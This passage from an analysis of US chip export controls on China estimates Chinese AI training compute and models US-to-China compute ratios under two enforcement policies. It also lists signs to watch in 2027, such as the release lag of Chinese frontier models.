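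At the usual rate, 81,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, and most of the 2026 Claude models took less compute than that. Huawei's chips would probably be slower in practice, and many customers seem to share the site. But by this estimate China already has a domestic cluster large enough for such a run, and two others may be about as big. Chinese developers are much shorter of compute for experiments, rollouts and serving customers than for a single large training run, because Horinger alone holds about a ninth of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

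The November rule may also change which work Chinese developers do at home. SemiAnalysis expects them to train in China and run models overseas, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI. Although domestic chips suit inference better than training, a large training cluster abroad now needs a licence, while a developer can spread inference over several smaller rentals. The Nvidia chips already in China would then be most valuable for training.

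### Two paths for enforcement

How severe the shortage becomes depends on whether Washington enforces its rules. Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, the Trump administration takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent compute through the large American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for the H200.

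| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 2030, weak Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Under strict enforcement, American companies would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese ones in 2027, instead of 6 times. This fits the estimates above, in which rented and restricted chips make up a large part of the Chinese total.

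By 2030, Chinese factories matter at least as much as American policy. Strict enforcement raises the ratio from 3 to 5 if those factories do well, and from 5 to 17 if they do badly. The controls would therefore add most to the American lead if China can't make its own replacements. But if tighter controls push China to develop those replacements sooner, as Nvidia argues, strict enforcement could lead to a ratio of 5 instead of 17, the same as under the transactional policy with weak Chinese production.

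Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. It adds that even the transactional policy requires ending smuggling and unregulated rentals, since Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to buy access on American terms.

### What to look for in 2027

A year of strict enforcement would be a much better test than the four years before it. At McGuire's growth rate, the compute used in frontier training runs doubles about every six months. If compute is what limits Chinese developers, doubling the compute gap should therefore add roughly six months to their lag at release, taking it from two or three months on Raschka's measure to eight or nine. If the lag stays near three months, and the lag in cybersecurity and on private benchmarks doesn't grow either, it will be much more plausible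 that reasoning models have made capability less dependent on chips.

The first months won't answer the question, because operators of existing services have until 17 February to obtain a licence and developers did much of the training for their early 2027 models before the rule came out. The effect on training should appear in the second half of the year, especially if Moonshot fails to keep its six-month interval between releases. Shortages of compute for serving users would appear sooner, as closed subscriptions, lower quotas or higher prices.

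Better safeguards against distillation could produce the same delays. Tracking American open-weight developers such as Amazon would help separate the two causes, because they have enough chips but presumably no better access to the answers of closed models. If the next Kimi and the next Ergo both fall further behind, the safeguards are a likely cause, but if only the Chinese models do, a shortage of chips is. Comparing Chinese companies with each other would also help, because the rule should hurt a company that relied on chips rented abroad more than one with its own domestic cluster.

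If the administration takes the transactional course instead, a steady lag would be weak evidence for either side, since Chinese companies would still have plenty of American compute. Under strict enforcement, Chinese models could also stay a few months behind while their developers turn away more and more customers. That would support the view that the controls now limit how widely China can use AI more than how good its best models are.
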